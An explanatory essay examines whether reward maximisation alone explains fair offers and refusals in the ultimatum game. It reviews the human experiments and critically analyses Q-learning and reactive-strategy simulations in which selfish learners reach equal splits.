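# Can reward maximisation alone explain fair bargaining?

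## The ultimatum game and what needs explaining

Economists and psychologists use the ultimatum game, a bargaining game for two players, to study fairness. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division, and if the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who wanted only money and would never meet the proposer again would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing. In experiments, people mostly offer close to half, and many reject low offers at their own expense.

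Researchers have attributed fair bargaining to reputation, punishment, a taste for fairness, imitation and social norms. Some recent computer simulations suggest that none of these may be necessary. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two learning programs play the ultimatum game, each adjusting its behaviour only to its own accumulated reward. Under some settings, both programs came to favour equal splits. Zheng and colleagues concluded that "the endogenous factor is sufficient to explain the emergence of fairness". Whether they are right depends on which facts need explaining and on what "maximising reward" means.

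### Rules, payoffs and equilibria

Set the sum at 1. The proposer offers the responder a share p and keeps the rest, 1 − p. The responder has an acceptance threshold q, the smallest offer that he or she will accept. The payoffs are then:

- 1 − p for the proposer and p for the responder, if p ≥ q;
- 0 for both, if p < q.

Most responders behave as if they had a minimum acceptable offer, although a few also refuse offers of more than half, as Güth and Kocher (2013) note in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*. They also stress that the sum is fixed. In other games that economists use to study cooperation, a player may be generous simply to raise the group's total earnings. A responder who rejects an offer can't have that motive, because a rejection leaves both players with nothing.

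Standard theory solves the game by backward induction, working out the last move first. Suppose the smallest unit of money is a cent. A responder who wants only money accepts any offer of at least one cent, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing, and is indifferent to an offer of zero. The proposer foresees this and offers one cent, or nothing if an indifferent responder seems likely to agree. This is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which carrying out any threat would be in the player's interest. As Falk sets out in the lecture slides *Bargaining experiments*, the derivation assumes that both players are rational and care only about their own money, and that each knows this about the other. The last assumption matters because a proposer who cares only about money, but doubts that the responder does, has a selfish reason to offer more.

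A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the ultimatum game, every possible split can be the outcome of one. Suppose the proposer offers a share x and the responder rejects anything below a threshold of x. The proposer would get nothing by offering less, because the responder would refuse, and would give up money unnecessarily by offering more. The responder would lose x by raising the threshold and gain nothing by lowering it, because the offer would still be x. An equal split is therefore an equilibrium outcome, and so is a split of 90 to 10 in either direction.

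The equal split fails the stricter standard, subgame perfection, because of the threat behind it. A responder with a threshold of one half must be ready to refuse an offer of 0.3, which means giving up 0.3. Subgame perfection requires that refusal to be the responder's best choice even if the proposer always offers one half, whereas the Nash condition leaves it untested.

So equal offers alone are weak evidence against self-interest. Güth and Kocher similarly consider the equal split less troublesome for game theory than responders' refusal of positive offers. Even these refusals do not refute game theory itself, according to van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, because its axioms allow a player to care about the whole outcome, including what the other player gets. The refusals count against the extra assumption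 that each player's payoff is only his or her own money, which Güth and Kocher call "material opportunism". This assumption matches reward maximisation as meant here, the pursuit of one's own material payoff without valuing fairness itself. If "reward" could include the pleasure of a fair deal, the claim that reward explains fairness would be true by definition.

### The first experiment

Werner Güth came to the game through an interest in fair division. He recalls in his survey with Kocher that he wanted the simplest possible model of strategic bargaining, and an alternative to the face-to-face experiments of the time, in which looks, signals or earlier acquaintance could sway the result. He received 1,000 German marks to run experiments through a September 1977 workshop for game theorists and social psychologists. He ran the ultimatum experiment in the autumn of 1979, and Güth, Schmittberger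 and Schwarze (1982) published it as *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*.

The sums were small, between 4 and 10 marks. In the first session, inexperienced players played 21 games. According to Falk, every proposer offered more than one mark, seven of the 21 offered exactly half, and the average offer was 37 per cent of the sum. A week later, players now with some experience played another 21 games. Only two proposers offered half this time, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, and responders rejected five offers. Over all 42 games, responders rejected 19 per cent of offers. Kirchsteiger (1994), in *The role of envy in ultimatum games*, puts the proposers' average demand at about 65 per cent, which fits these figures.

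Experience therefore moved offers somewhat closer to the theoretical prediction, but they remained far from it. One repetition after a week is weak evidence about learning in either direction.

Van Damme and colleagues describe a second game in the 1982 paper, which few people remember. The proposer sorts five black chips and nine white ones into two piles, and the responder picks a pile. Every chip is worth 2 to the proposer, while the responder values black chips at 2 and white ones at 1. A selfish proposer separates the colours. The responder then does best with the black pile, worth 10, which leaves the proposer the white pile, worth 18. By taking the white pile instead, the responder would give up only 1 unit and cut the proposer's earnings from 18 to 10. Although the responder would lose so little by punishing the proposer, the selfish prediction did much better in this game than in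 the ultimatum game. Van Damme and colleagues suggest that the unfairness is obvious in the ultimatum game but takes some arithmetic to see in this one, and that people may accept the outcome more readily because dividing and choosing is familiar from ordinary life. Either way, the result is a problem for any theory on which people punish greed whenever they lose little by doing so.

### The pattern since 1982

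Later experiments gave more consistent results. Güth and Kocher report that proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum on average, and that responders almost always accept such offers. The acceptance rate falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero below 20 per cent. Falk pools 875 offers from studies in several countries, of which 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent.

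A purely selfish proposer should be generous to responders like these. An equal split that the responder is sure to accept earns the proposer 0.5. An offer of 0.15 earns the proposer 0.85 if accepted, so it earns more on average only if responders accept it more than 59 per cent of the time (0.5 divided by 0.85), and they accept it far less often than that. Güth and Kocher conclude that, given actual rejection rates, the most profitable offer is either the equal split or around 40 per cent.

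Experimenters have tested whether the artificial setting explains the results by raising the stakes, changing the country, tightening the anonymity and giving players more practice. Some of these changes affect the results, but Samuelson (2005), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, found no combination of conditions that produces the subgame-perfect outcome reliably enough to set the other results aside. In one comparison that Falk cites, proposers dividing $100 offered about the same share as proposers dividing $10, and some responders refused as much as $30. Carelessness does not explain the refusals either. Güth and Kocher allow that random mistakes could make low offers fail somewhat more often, but not nearly as often as they do.

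Equal splits depend more on the experimental conditions than refusals do. Half is the usual offer when the money is a windfall. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles in the 1980s, buyers paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder. Proposers then offered about a third of the money, and hardly any offered half.

A full explanation has to reproduce at least these facts:

- Most proposers offer far more than the smallest unit, and the equal split is the most common offer.
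- Responders refuse positive offers, and refuse more often the lower the offer is.
- Both happen in single encounters between anonymous players, where neither can expect a later benefit.
- Populations differ, with average offers in one set of small-scale societies running from 26 to 58 per cent.

Proposers' and responders' behaviour may have different causes. Fear of rejection explains part of the proposers' generosity, since people give considerably less in the dictator game, where the responder cannot reject the offer. Refusing an offer in a single encounter is not profitable for the responder, so refusals are harder to explain by reward alone.

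### What "maximising reward" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a reward maximiser is a player who calculates the best move in one isolated encounter, and backward induction predicts what that player will do. This can explain generous offers if the proposer expects the responder to refuse low ones, but it cannot explain why the responder would refuse them.

A player may also calculate over many encounters. Suppose the same proposer keeps offering a share l below one half, and a single refusal would raise every later offer to one half. The discount factor, γ, is the weight the responder gives to a payoff one round later. Accepting l forever is worth l/(1 − γ), while refusing once and then collecting one half forever is worth γ/(2(1 − γ)). Refusal therefore pays whenever γ is greater than 2l. The responder needs a discount factor above 0.6 to gain from refusing an offer of 0.3, but only above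 0.2 for an offer of 0.1, so a patient and selfish responder has most reason to refuse the lowest offers. This argument assumes that the proposer gives in. A proposer who expects the responder to tire of earning nothing may hold out, and many different splits can then be stable. Theorists have studied repeated play mostly through the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation, and *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) describes the repeated ultimatum game as relatively unexplored.

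A trial-and-error learner need not know the rules, the opponent's motives or even that there is an opponent. It tries actions, records what they earn and repeats those that have earned most. The programs in *Decoding fairness* use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state, where a state is whatever the learner can see or remember when it chooses. Economists have long been interested in this kind of learning. Samuelson observes that they usually expect equilibrium because they think experience pushes people towards it, not because they think people work it out. He adds that in bargaining games this push can be weak, so a little noise may keep learners far from the subgame-perfect outcome for a very long time. But he also asks what a responder could have to learn in so simple a game. Accepting brings p and refusing brings nothing,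 and a responder can discover more than that only if today's refusal affects tomorrow's offers.

All of this concerns how a disposition to act fairly might arise, not why a person acts fairly now. Someone who angrily refuses 10 per cent from a stranger may be acting on a real dislike of unfair treatment, with no thought of future gain. That dislike may still come from years of dealing with the same few people, when refusing bad terms was to their advantage. Van Damme and colleagues make the related point that people bring experience from earlier games to a new one. An experiment that detects a preference for fairness therefore does not refute the claim that the preference originated in reward, and a simulation in which selfish learners become fair does not show that people lack such a preference.

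### The rival mechanisms and the two labels

The older accounts add different things to the selfish player of the textbook:

- Reputation: if others can find out how a person behaved before, a record of fair offers or of refusing bad ones brings better deals later.
- Costly punishment: responders give up some payoff to lower the payoff of a greedy proposer, and so give proposers a reason to offer more.
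- Fairness preferences: people value equal outcomes or fair intentions for their own sake, or, in Kirchsteiger's less flattering version, they envy whoever gets more.
- Imitation: players copy the strategies of others who earn more, and chance or the layout of the population can help fair strategies to spread.
- Social norms: people follow a shared rule because they expect others to follow it and to demand it of them.

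Zheng and colleagues call an explanation "endogenous" if it draws only on the agent's own drive for reward, and "exogenous" if it adds something else. They describe the earlier explanations as mostly exogenous, and list among them population structure, how players take on roles, noise, reputation, spite and empathy. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction and repeats the conclusion that exogenous factors are unnecessary.

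The term "exogenous" is a little misleading, because it covers spite and empathy, which are internal to a person. The distinction is between the pursuit of one's own payoff and everything else. On that reading, a built-in concern for fairness is also exogenous, and *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) studies learners that pursue a fairness objective alongside their payoff. Zheng and colleagues do not list a fixed partner, a memory of the previous round or a high weight on future reward among the exogenous factors, although the two learners in their main simulation have all three when they arrive at equal splits.

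## How two reward-maximising learners reach an equal split

Zheng and colleagues simulated two programs that play only each other, for about a hundred million rounds. How much we can conclude from the programs' equal splits depends on what they can choose, what they store and how they revise it.

### The choices and the payoffs

The sum is again 1, but the proposer has only three possible offers: a low one, l; an equal one, 0.5; and an over-generous one, h. The responder picks an acceptance threshold from the same three numbers. Both choose independently, so the responder commits itself before seeing the offer. In the main runs l is 0.3 and h is 0.8, which gives these payoffs, with the proposer's first:

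| Offer | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |

The three combinations in which the offer equals the threshold are Nash equilibria of a single round. An offer of 0.5 to a responder with a threshold of 0.3 is not an equilibrium, because the proposer could cut the offer to 0.3 and earn 0.7. Here, "fair play" means an offer and a threshold of 0.5, and "low play" means an offer and a threshold of l. Zheng and colleagues call low play the "rational" strategy.

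A threshold of 0.3 earns the responder at least as much in that round as either of the others, whatever the proposer offers. A higher threshold can therefore benefit the responder only through its effect on later offers.

### What a Q-learner stores and how it revises it

Before each round, a program has only the offer and threshold from the previous round as information. With three possible offers and three possible thresholds, there are nine possible states. Each program has two Q-tables, one for proposing and one for responding, and the two programs swap roles every round. Each Q-table holds 27 numbers, one for each of the three possible actions in each state. All the numbers start at random values between 0 and 1.

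Q(s, a) is a learner's estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Each round of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a reward of r per round adds up to r/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, 0.3 per round adds up to 3 and 0.5 per round adds up to 5.

On average, a program takes the action with the highest Q in its current state in 99 rounds out of 100 and picks an action at random in the other. Without this exploration, it could settle on the first action that worked and never test whether another worked better. A random pick sometimes matches the usual choice, so at least one of the two programs departs from its usual choice in about one round in 75.

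After each round, a program revises the one number it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × highest Q in the new state]

The term in square brackets is the round's payoff plus the value of the best action in the next state, discounted by γ. The learning rate, α, sets how far the old estimate moves towards this sum. The updated estimate keeps nine-tenths of the old one when α is 0.1, but only one-tenth when α is 0.9. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe learners with a large α as forgetful and learners with a small γ as short-sighted.

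An example shows how a refusal can come to look profitable. Suppose that α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the last round was low play. The responder's estimate for a threshold of 0.5 in this state is 3. It tries that threshold, the proposer offers 0.3 again, and the deal fails. The reward is 0, and the new state is an offer of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the highest Q in that new state is 5, which is what steady fair play from the next round onwards would be worth. The revised estimate is:

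0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.7 + 0.45 = 3.15

The estimate has gone up, although the round earned nothing. If the highest Q in the new state had been only 3, the value of steady low play, the estimate for refusing would have fallen to 2.7 + 0.27 = 2.97. The program has no built-in rule that refusing brings better offers, so it can only learn the value of 5 from earlier rounds in which a higher offer followed a refusal.

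Q-learning's estimates have been proven to converge on the true values if the learner's surroundings follow fixed rules, it keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks in a suitable way. The proof doesn't cover two programs that learn from each other, because each one's surroundings change whenever the other revises its table. Zheng and colleagues therefore had to run simulations to find out where their pairs would settle.

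### Where fair play appears

For each combination of α and γ, Zheng and colleagues ran the model 100 times, discarded the first hundred million rounds of each run and averaged the next thousand. With l = 0.3 and h = 0.8, fair play dominates where α is small and γ is large, and in part of that region nearly all offers and thresholds are 0.5. Low play dominates almost everywhere else. Offers of 0.8 are rare except among learners that are both forgetful (large α) and short-sighted (small γ).

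Most of the detailed results use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. A later paper from the same group, *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, reports about 85 per cent equal offers and 85 per cent equal thresholds for this setting, with the rest low. Settled pairs tend to stay where they are, so the figure is best read as the share of pairs that become fair, rather than the share of rounds in which a typical pair is fair.

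Fair play becomes less common as the low offer becomes less insulting:

- At l = 0.1, nearly all learners end in fair play.
- At l = 0.25, about 80 per cent do, and about 20 per cent end in low play.
- At l = 0.45, fair play and low play are roughly equal.

The share should fall as l rises from 0.25 to 0.3, but the figures are 80 and 85 per cent, so both are approximate. The size of the over-generous offer has little effect, because fewer than 5 per cent of choices are over-generous at any size Zheng and colleagues tried. When they repeated the search over α and γ with l at 0.4 and h at 0.6, the fair region was in the same corner but smaller, and fair play needed a smaller α and a larger γ.

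### From random play to a settled pair

Zheng and colleagues divide the learning into two phases. In the first, the programs stop making choices that cause deals to fail. Play is close to random at the start, so averages from the payoff table show which choices do worst. Against a proposer choosing at random, a threshold of 0.3 earns 0.53 per round, a threshold of 0.5 earns 0.43 and a threshold of 0.8 earns 0.27, so responders abandon 0.8 first. Proposers then give up the offer of 0.8, because once no responder demands that much, an offer of 0.5 also always succeeds and leaves the proposer with 0.5 instead of 0.2. The combination of a 0.3 offer and a 0.5 threshold also disappears, because neither player earns anything from it.

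By about round 60,000, nearly every deal succeeds. Three combinations remain: fair play, low play, and a mismatch in which the proposer offers 0.5 to a responder who would have accepted 0.3.

In the second phase the mismatched pair disappears. Its responder earns 0.5 whether its threshold is 0.3 or 0.5, so it has no immediate reason to prefer either. A threshold of 0.5 would protect it against a cut in the offer, and Zheng and colleagues call its preference for 0.3 "a bit counterintuitive". They attribute this preference to how the program updates its table. If the responder keeps its threshold at 0.3 and the proposer offers 0.5 again, the same state recurs, and the program repeatedly raises the same entry. If the responder switches to 0.5, it moves to a different state, and the credit goes to other entries. The proposer eventually discovers that an offer of 0.3 also succeeds and earns it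 0.7, and the pair falls into low play.

When the responder in low play tries a threshold of 0.5, the next deal fails. If the proposer then raises its offer, both programs start earning 0.5 per round, their estimates for fair play rise, and the pair stays fair. If the proposer keeps offering 0.3, the responder earns nothing until it returns to its old threshold, and low play becomes stable. The programs therefore usually reach an equal split by moving from the mismatched pair to low play and then to fair play, and they need at least one refusal to get there.

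Fair play can also break down at this stage. A responder that lowers its threshold to 0.3 through random exploration still receives 0.5. If the proposer then happens to try a lower offer, the deal succeeds and the pair moves into low play. Zheng and colleagues counted how often the pair moved from each combination to each of the others, and found that this movement away from fair play was the weakest of the three net flows.

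They describe the result as a branching process, because a pair takes one branch early and exploration rarely moves it off that branch afterwards. The late-stage counts still show a slight circulation from fair play to the mismatched pair, then to low play and back. It is too small to change the overall shares, which were steady when measured after 23 million rounds.

### The responder's patience

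Only the responder can start the move from low play to fair play, because the proposer earns 0.7 per round under low play and has no incentive to change. The responder gives up 0.3 in the round it refuses, but could earn an extra 0.2 in every round after that.

A responder that calculated its total reward would gain from such a refusal only if γ were greater than 2l, which is 0.6 here. The learners don't calculate this, but their estimates move towards the same totals, and the condition fits several simulation results surprisingly well. Zheng and colleagues identify one setting, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.12, at which fair play and low play are equally common, and γ is exactly 2l there. In the runs with γ fixed at 0.9, the two are equally common at about l = 0.45, which is half of γ. The condition would also explain why the fair region shrinks when l rises to 0.4, since γ then has to be above 0.8.

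Zheng and colleagues do not make this comparison, and a few matching points don't establish a law. The condition also can't fully explain the results. With l at 0.3 and γ at 0.9, the responder has ample reason to hold out, yet some pairs still get stuck in low play because the proposer does not give way in time.

A short-sighted responder, with γ at 0.1, values steady low play at 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, and a refusal followed by steady fair play at 0.1 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.06. Holding out would leave it worse off even if it were certain to work. In the simulation with α and γ both at 0.1, every combination except low play was unstable. Zheng and colleagues likewise explain that a responder that gives future reward so little weight has nothing to gain from a higher threshold.

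### The proposer's memory

How quickly a proposer gives way depends on α. Suppose a pair has settled into low play with γ at 0.9. The proposer's estimate for offering 0.3 is 0.7/0.1 = 7, and its estimate for offering 0.5 is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Now the responder refuses once. The proposer earns nothing, and the best it can look forward to is fair play, worth 5 from the next round. With α at 0.1, its estimate for the low offer falls to:

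0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.3 + 0.45 = 6.75

That is still well above 5, so the proposer will make the low offer again the next time it is in this state. It would take about sixteen such refusals to bring the estimate below 5, and every accepted low offer in between would push it back up. This helps explain why pairs branch early. At the start, all the estimates lie between 0 and 1, and a few refusals can change which action has the highest estimate. Once the estimates have grown to 5 or 7, the occasional random refusal makes little difference.

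Zheng and colleagues used the same reasoning to derive a boundary. They asked what learning rate would make a single refusal just enough to bring the proposer's estimate for the low offer down to its estimate for the equal one. Write the two settled values as 0.7/(1 − γ) and 0.5/(1 − γ). The condition is then:

(1 − α) × 0.7/(1 − γ) + α × γ × 0.5/(1 − γ) = 0.5/(1 − γ)

Multiplying through by (1 − γ) and solving for α gives:

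α = 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ)

At γ = 0.9, a single refusal makes a settled proposer switch if α is above 0.8, but not if it is below.

This formula gives the α at which proposers start to change their offers readily, which is different from the edge of the fair region. Fair play needs a small α, whereas the α given by the formula rises with γ. At γ = 0.6 the formula gives α = 0.5, but Zheng and colleagues found fair and low play equally common at α = 0.12. They compared the curve with a map of where their simulations produced the mismatched pair, the state in which the proposer offers 0.5 and the responder would accept 0.3. One would expect this state when a proposer raises its offer too readily and the responder has not held out for more. The curve fits the map well except as γ approaches 1, where they attribute the discrepancy to the slow convergence of the simulations.

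The paper's method could not produce a matching boundary for the responder. It examines how a player settled in low play reacts when the other player explores. If the proposer explores by offering 0.5, the responder earns more without changing its threshold, so it has no reason to raise it. The paper therefore has no formula for the part of the process that the responder starts by refusing.

The two forgetful cases that they examined both lie above the proposer's boundary:

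- With α and γ both at 0.9, the players value the future but overwrite nine-tenths of an estimate every time they use it. Movement between states becomes erratic. After a round of low play, the pair moves to the mismatched state about 47 per cent of the time, so the proposer often raises its offer without needing to. Fair play occurs, but neither player keeps to it reliably.
- With α at 0.9 and γ at 0.1, responders settle on the lowest threshold because it secures a deal at once. Proposers develop almost no preference and drift among all three offers, including 0.8.

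An equal split thus lasts only if both players hold steady, but a forgetful proposer is easy to push and a forgetful responder doesn't push consistently. In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had found much the same pattern in another game, in which one player can give money to a second, the amount triples, and the second decides whether to return half of it. Trust and repayment became common when α was small and γ large. Forgetful learners (large α) kept too little of their experience to learn from it, and short-sighted ones (small γ) could not build up a cycle in which trust is repaid and repayment leads to more trust.

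There is some doubt about the boundary results because the captions to the boundary maps and to the diagrams of movement between states give an exploration rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in the main runs. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the players in the even-split case explored much more often than those behind the 85 per cent figure. The difference could matter, since in *Decoding trust* more exploration steadily reduced trust.

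### Random roles, fixed roles and a line of fifty

Zheng and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the two programs taking turns as proposer. They reran the model, first with roles assigned at random each round and then with one program always proposing. In both versions fair play fell as l rose, much as before, and h had little effect unless it was close to 0.5.

The fixed-role version is more informative than the alternating one. When players alternate, low play earns each of them 0.7 as proposer and 0.3 as responder, which averages 0.5, the same as equal splits. Each round is still unequal, and each program records this in its separate table for the responder's role, but neither player earns more than the other over time. With fixed roles, low play gives one player 0.7 and the other 0.3 in every round. Fair play still emerges there, so it can't be a by-product of taking turns.

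The other check placed 50 players along a line, each playing with its two nearest neighbours. In the long run, players made the fair choice more than 80 per cent of the time and the low choice otherwise. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the result holds at the population level. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because each player keeps separate Q-tables for each neighbour. Players never meet strangers, and what they learn from one neighbour doesn't affect how they treat the other, so the line amounts to a set of two-player games running side by side. The group made the same point about its earlier trust model, calling the outcome "by nature pairwise". *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* also cites a different Q-learning model on a two-dimensional lattice, in which a small α and a large γ again favoured fairness.

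### The comparison with human refusals

Zheng and colleagues also claim that the model reproduces the way people respond to offers of different sizes. They report that responders are more likely to accept offers of 45 to 50 per cent, and that they reject offers below 20 per cent with a probability of 80 per cent. If the learners really behaved like this, the model would explain refusals as well as generous offers, and refusals are the harder of the two to explain.

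The figures, however, come from the share of learners that hold each threshold at the end of a run, not from a count of refusals. When l is 0.2, about 80 per cent of responders have a threshold of 0.5 and so would refuse an offer of 0.2. They hardly ever receive one, because they are almost always paired with proposers that have learned to offer 0.5. The responders that do receive low offers have learned to accept them.

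Once a pair has settled, a deal fails only when exploration disrupts it. Exploration directly causes a failure in fewer than one round in a hundred, though one failure may lead to another. Responders therefore accept a settled proposer's low offers almost every time. By contrast, human responders in Güth's first experiments rejected 19 per cent of the offers they received. Refusals in the model are essential to raising offers, but they occur during learning and almost disappear afterwards.

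Even if one accepts thresholds as a stand-in for refusals, each value of l belongs to a separate simulation with its own menu of three offers, so the curve does not show how one set of responders would treat a range of offers. The curve also matches human behaviour better for low offers than for high ones. At the low end it looks reasonable. *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game* puts the human refusal rate at about half for offers below 30 per cent, and *A brief review* gives about half for offers below 20 per cent, although other summaries put refusals of such small offers much higher. With l at 0.45, roughly half the learners hold a threshold of 0.5, so by the same reading about half of them would refuse an offer of 45 per cent, which people almost always accept.

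The model matches the direction of the human pattern, in that its responders are more willing to hold out against a very low offer than against a nearly equal one. This is because a responder who refuses 0.1 gives up little and may gain 0.4 per round, while one who refuses 0.45 gives up a lot and may gain only 0.05.

### How far the authors' conclusion follows

The simulation supports part of Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that exogenous factors "are not needed". The programs do not imitate others, have no reputation to protect and gain nothing from equality itself, yet most pairs reach equal splits under some settings. Selfish learners therefore do not always drift to the lowest offer. However, each program keeps the same partner and remembers the last round.

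Another difficulty is that the menu of offers is short. With l at 0.3, there is no offer between 0.3 and 0.5, so the first step up for a responder that wants more than the low offer is the equal split. Nothing in the learning rule refers to equality. If the menu were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, by the same argument it would be worthwhile for a patient responder to hold out for 0.4, and reward maximisation would then explain a 60 to 40 split. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real offers are continuous and suggest extending the model with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table. The simulation shows that learners can move beyond the lowest offer, but until someone extends the model this way, it is much less clear that they would stop at one half.

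One reason two reward-maximising learners might come close to an equal split is that their starting behaviour is random. Suppose a proposer can offer any share p to a responder whose acceptance threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The responder accepts with probability p, so the proposer earns p(1 − p) on average, which is greatest when p is one half. Random starting thresholds therefore favour equal offers before either player has learned anything. This effect depends on the assumed starting thresholds and weakens as responders learn. If a responder always accepts 0.5, a proposer choosing between 0.3 and 0.5 earns more by offering 0.3 once the responder accepts it more than about 71 per cent of the time (0.5 divided by 0.7).

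Zheng and colleagues also accept that only behavioural experiments can show whether reinforcement learning reliably explains how people act. In their later *Brief review*, they concede that other models of adaptive learning or limited rationality may reproduce the same patterns.

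## What the learners must remember, see and want

In the simulated pairs that reached equal splits, each learner had a fixed partner, remembered the last round and gave a high weight to future reward. Several calculations and two newer models show how much the equal splits depend on these conditions.

### How long each side can hold out

With fixed roles, a single refusal that raises every later offer from l to 0.5 pays if γ is above 2l. A more stubborn proposer might switch to 0.5 only after k refusals. Holding out is then worth γᵏ × 0.5/(1 − γ) to the responder, against l/(1 − γ) for accepting, so it is better when

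γᵏ > l/0.5

With l at 0.3 and γ at 0.9, the responder can refuse up to four times without losing reward overall, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66 and 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. If the offer is 0.1, it can refuse up to fifteen times.

The proposer can make a similar calculation. If the responder will give up after m refusals, waiting is worth γᵐ × 0.7/(1 − γ) to the proposer, while conceding at once is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Waiting is better when γᵐ is greater than 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. With γ at 0.9, the proposer does better by waiting through three refusals, but not four.

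The responder can therefore hold out slightly longer than the proposer, and a proposer who knew this would concede. But the learning programs have no information about how long either side can hold out, and a higher γ lengthens both times, so a high γ alone doesn't determine who gives way.

### When patience helps the proposer

*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, by the physicists Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, shows what happens when the responder concedes too soon. The game has only two offers, an equal one (h = 0.5) and a low one (l). The same two players meet in every round, and the proposer makes an offer at the same time as the responder states a demand. The deal fails only if the offer is low and the demand is high. After each round, another follows with probability δ, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The probability δ reduces the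 weight of later payoffs just as γ does.

Each player follows a reactive strategy, which means that its move depends only on the partner's previous move. There are four such strategies without any randomness:

- Fair players always offer or demand half.
- Unfair players always offer or demand the low amount.
- Compliers start with half and then copy the partner, so a complier proposer offers whatever the responder last demanded.
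- Anti-compliers start with half and then do the opposite of what the partner last did.

Mandal and colleagues model one population of proposers and another of responders. Strategies that earn more spread through each population, but no individual learns. They ask whether a fair pairing of strategies can survive when a few unfair players enter. A pairing passes their test if, for every small mixture of newcomers, the established strategy earns more than the mixture in at least one of the two populations.

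Two compliers open with half and stay there, so the proposer earns 1 − h per round. A proposer who always offers the low amount loses the first round against a complier responder, who opens by demanding half. The responder then copies the low offer, and the proposer keeps 1 − l in every later round. That averages δ(1 − l) per round. The complier pairing therefore resists always-unfair players only while δ is below a critical value:

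δc = (1 − h)/(1 − l)

In the paper's long-run simulations, l is 0.05, so the critical value is about 0.53, which corresponds to a game of only 2.1 rounds on average. If l were 0.3, the critical value would be 0.71, or 3.5 rounds. The proposer's calculation above also gave 0.71, because in both cases the proposer is deciding whether to put up with one refusal in return for low offers from then on. Longer games make that worthwhile and so undermine fairness between compliers.

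A responder who always demands half removes this opportunity. A proposer who always offers low earns nothing from such a "tough" responder, while a complier proposer earns half in every round. Mandal and colleagues found that a complier proposer and a tough responder together resist the always-unfair pair, however long the game is.

However, it fails the test when the newcomers are an unfair pair of always-low proposers and complier responders. This is probably because tough and complier responders earn the same as long as proposers comply, so chance can replace the tough ones with compliers. If the game is long enough, low proposers can then move in. The Q-learning pairs had a similar weakness, because a responder that always receives half has no immediate reason to keep its threshold at half. The always-unfair pair is stable against all the fair pairs, so the outcome in this model also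 depends on where the players start.

To see whether fairness could arise from an unfair start, Mandal and colleagues simulated populations of 2 to 100 players in each role, with occasional mutations, for 100,000 generations. When payoffs strongly affected which strategies spread, fair play was more common in short games. In large populations, fair play dropped suddenly once δ passed the critical value. With 50 players in each role and δ at 0.3, an average of 1.4 rounds, fair play came mostly from complier proposers paired with complier or tough responders. With δ at 0.9, an average of ten rounds, pairs of compliers almost disappeared, and complier proposers paired with tough responders accounted for most of the remaining fair play.

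This result differs from the Q-learning simulations, in which patience favoured equal splits, because a complier responder always gives in after one refused offer, however much it could gain by continuing. A Q-learning responder can learn to keep refusing. Patience therefore promotes fair offers only if the responder uses it to hold out.

The model has limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. In the usual game the responder answers an offer that has already been made, and real players sometimes make mistakes. If two compliers were playing, one accidental low offer would make every second deal fail from then on, because the proposer would copy the earlier high demand while the responder copied the low offer. With a tough responder, the pair would return to equal splits in the next round.

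### Punishment under another name

When a Q-learning responder refuses 0.3, it gives up 0.3 and the proposer loses 0.7, and the proposer may then offer more. This closely resembles costly punishment. Mandal and colleagues say that the tough responder punishes the unfair proposer. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes responders as accepting an immediate loss and "forcing proposers to raise their offer". A critic could reasonably say that the simulations still contain punishment, because the learners have reinvented it.

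The learner has no desire to punish. It records only its own payoffs, so the proposer's loss has no value to it. It comes to prefer refusing only if better offers seem likely to follow. This is a real advantage over theories that start from a desire to punish, because the refusals come out of the learning process, while those theories must either assume the desire or explain it separately.

Both points are correct, because one concerns the act and the other the motive. The simulations show that fair splits can arise without a motive to punish, but a pair in low play still needs a refusal, which is a punishing act, to get out of it.

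The two motives also lead to different behaviour. A responder that refuses for future gain should stop refusing when there is no later round with the same proposer, or when it gives later rounds little weight. Short-sighted Q-learners do settle for low offers. Someone who dislikes being treated unfairly would still refuse. People refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again, so the future-gain account needs a further assumption, such as that they are following a habit formed with regular partners.

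Zheng and colleagues simulated a trust game in which settled learners invest after the partner has repaid them and withhold investment after a betrayal. The researchers call this a "punishment-like policy", but withholding is also the safer choice in the short run. A player who invests everything in a partner who keeps it all ends up with nothing, while one who doesn't invest keeps the original sum. Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game is harder to learn, because the responder gives up money that it could certainly have had, so the trust game result is of limited help here.

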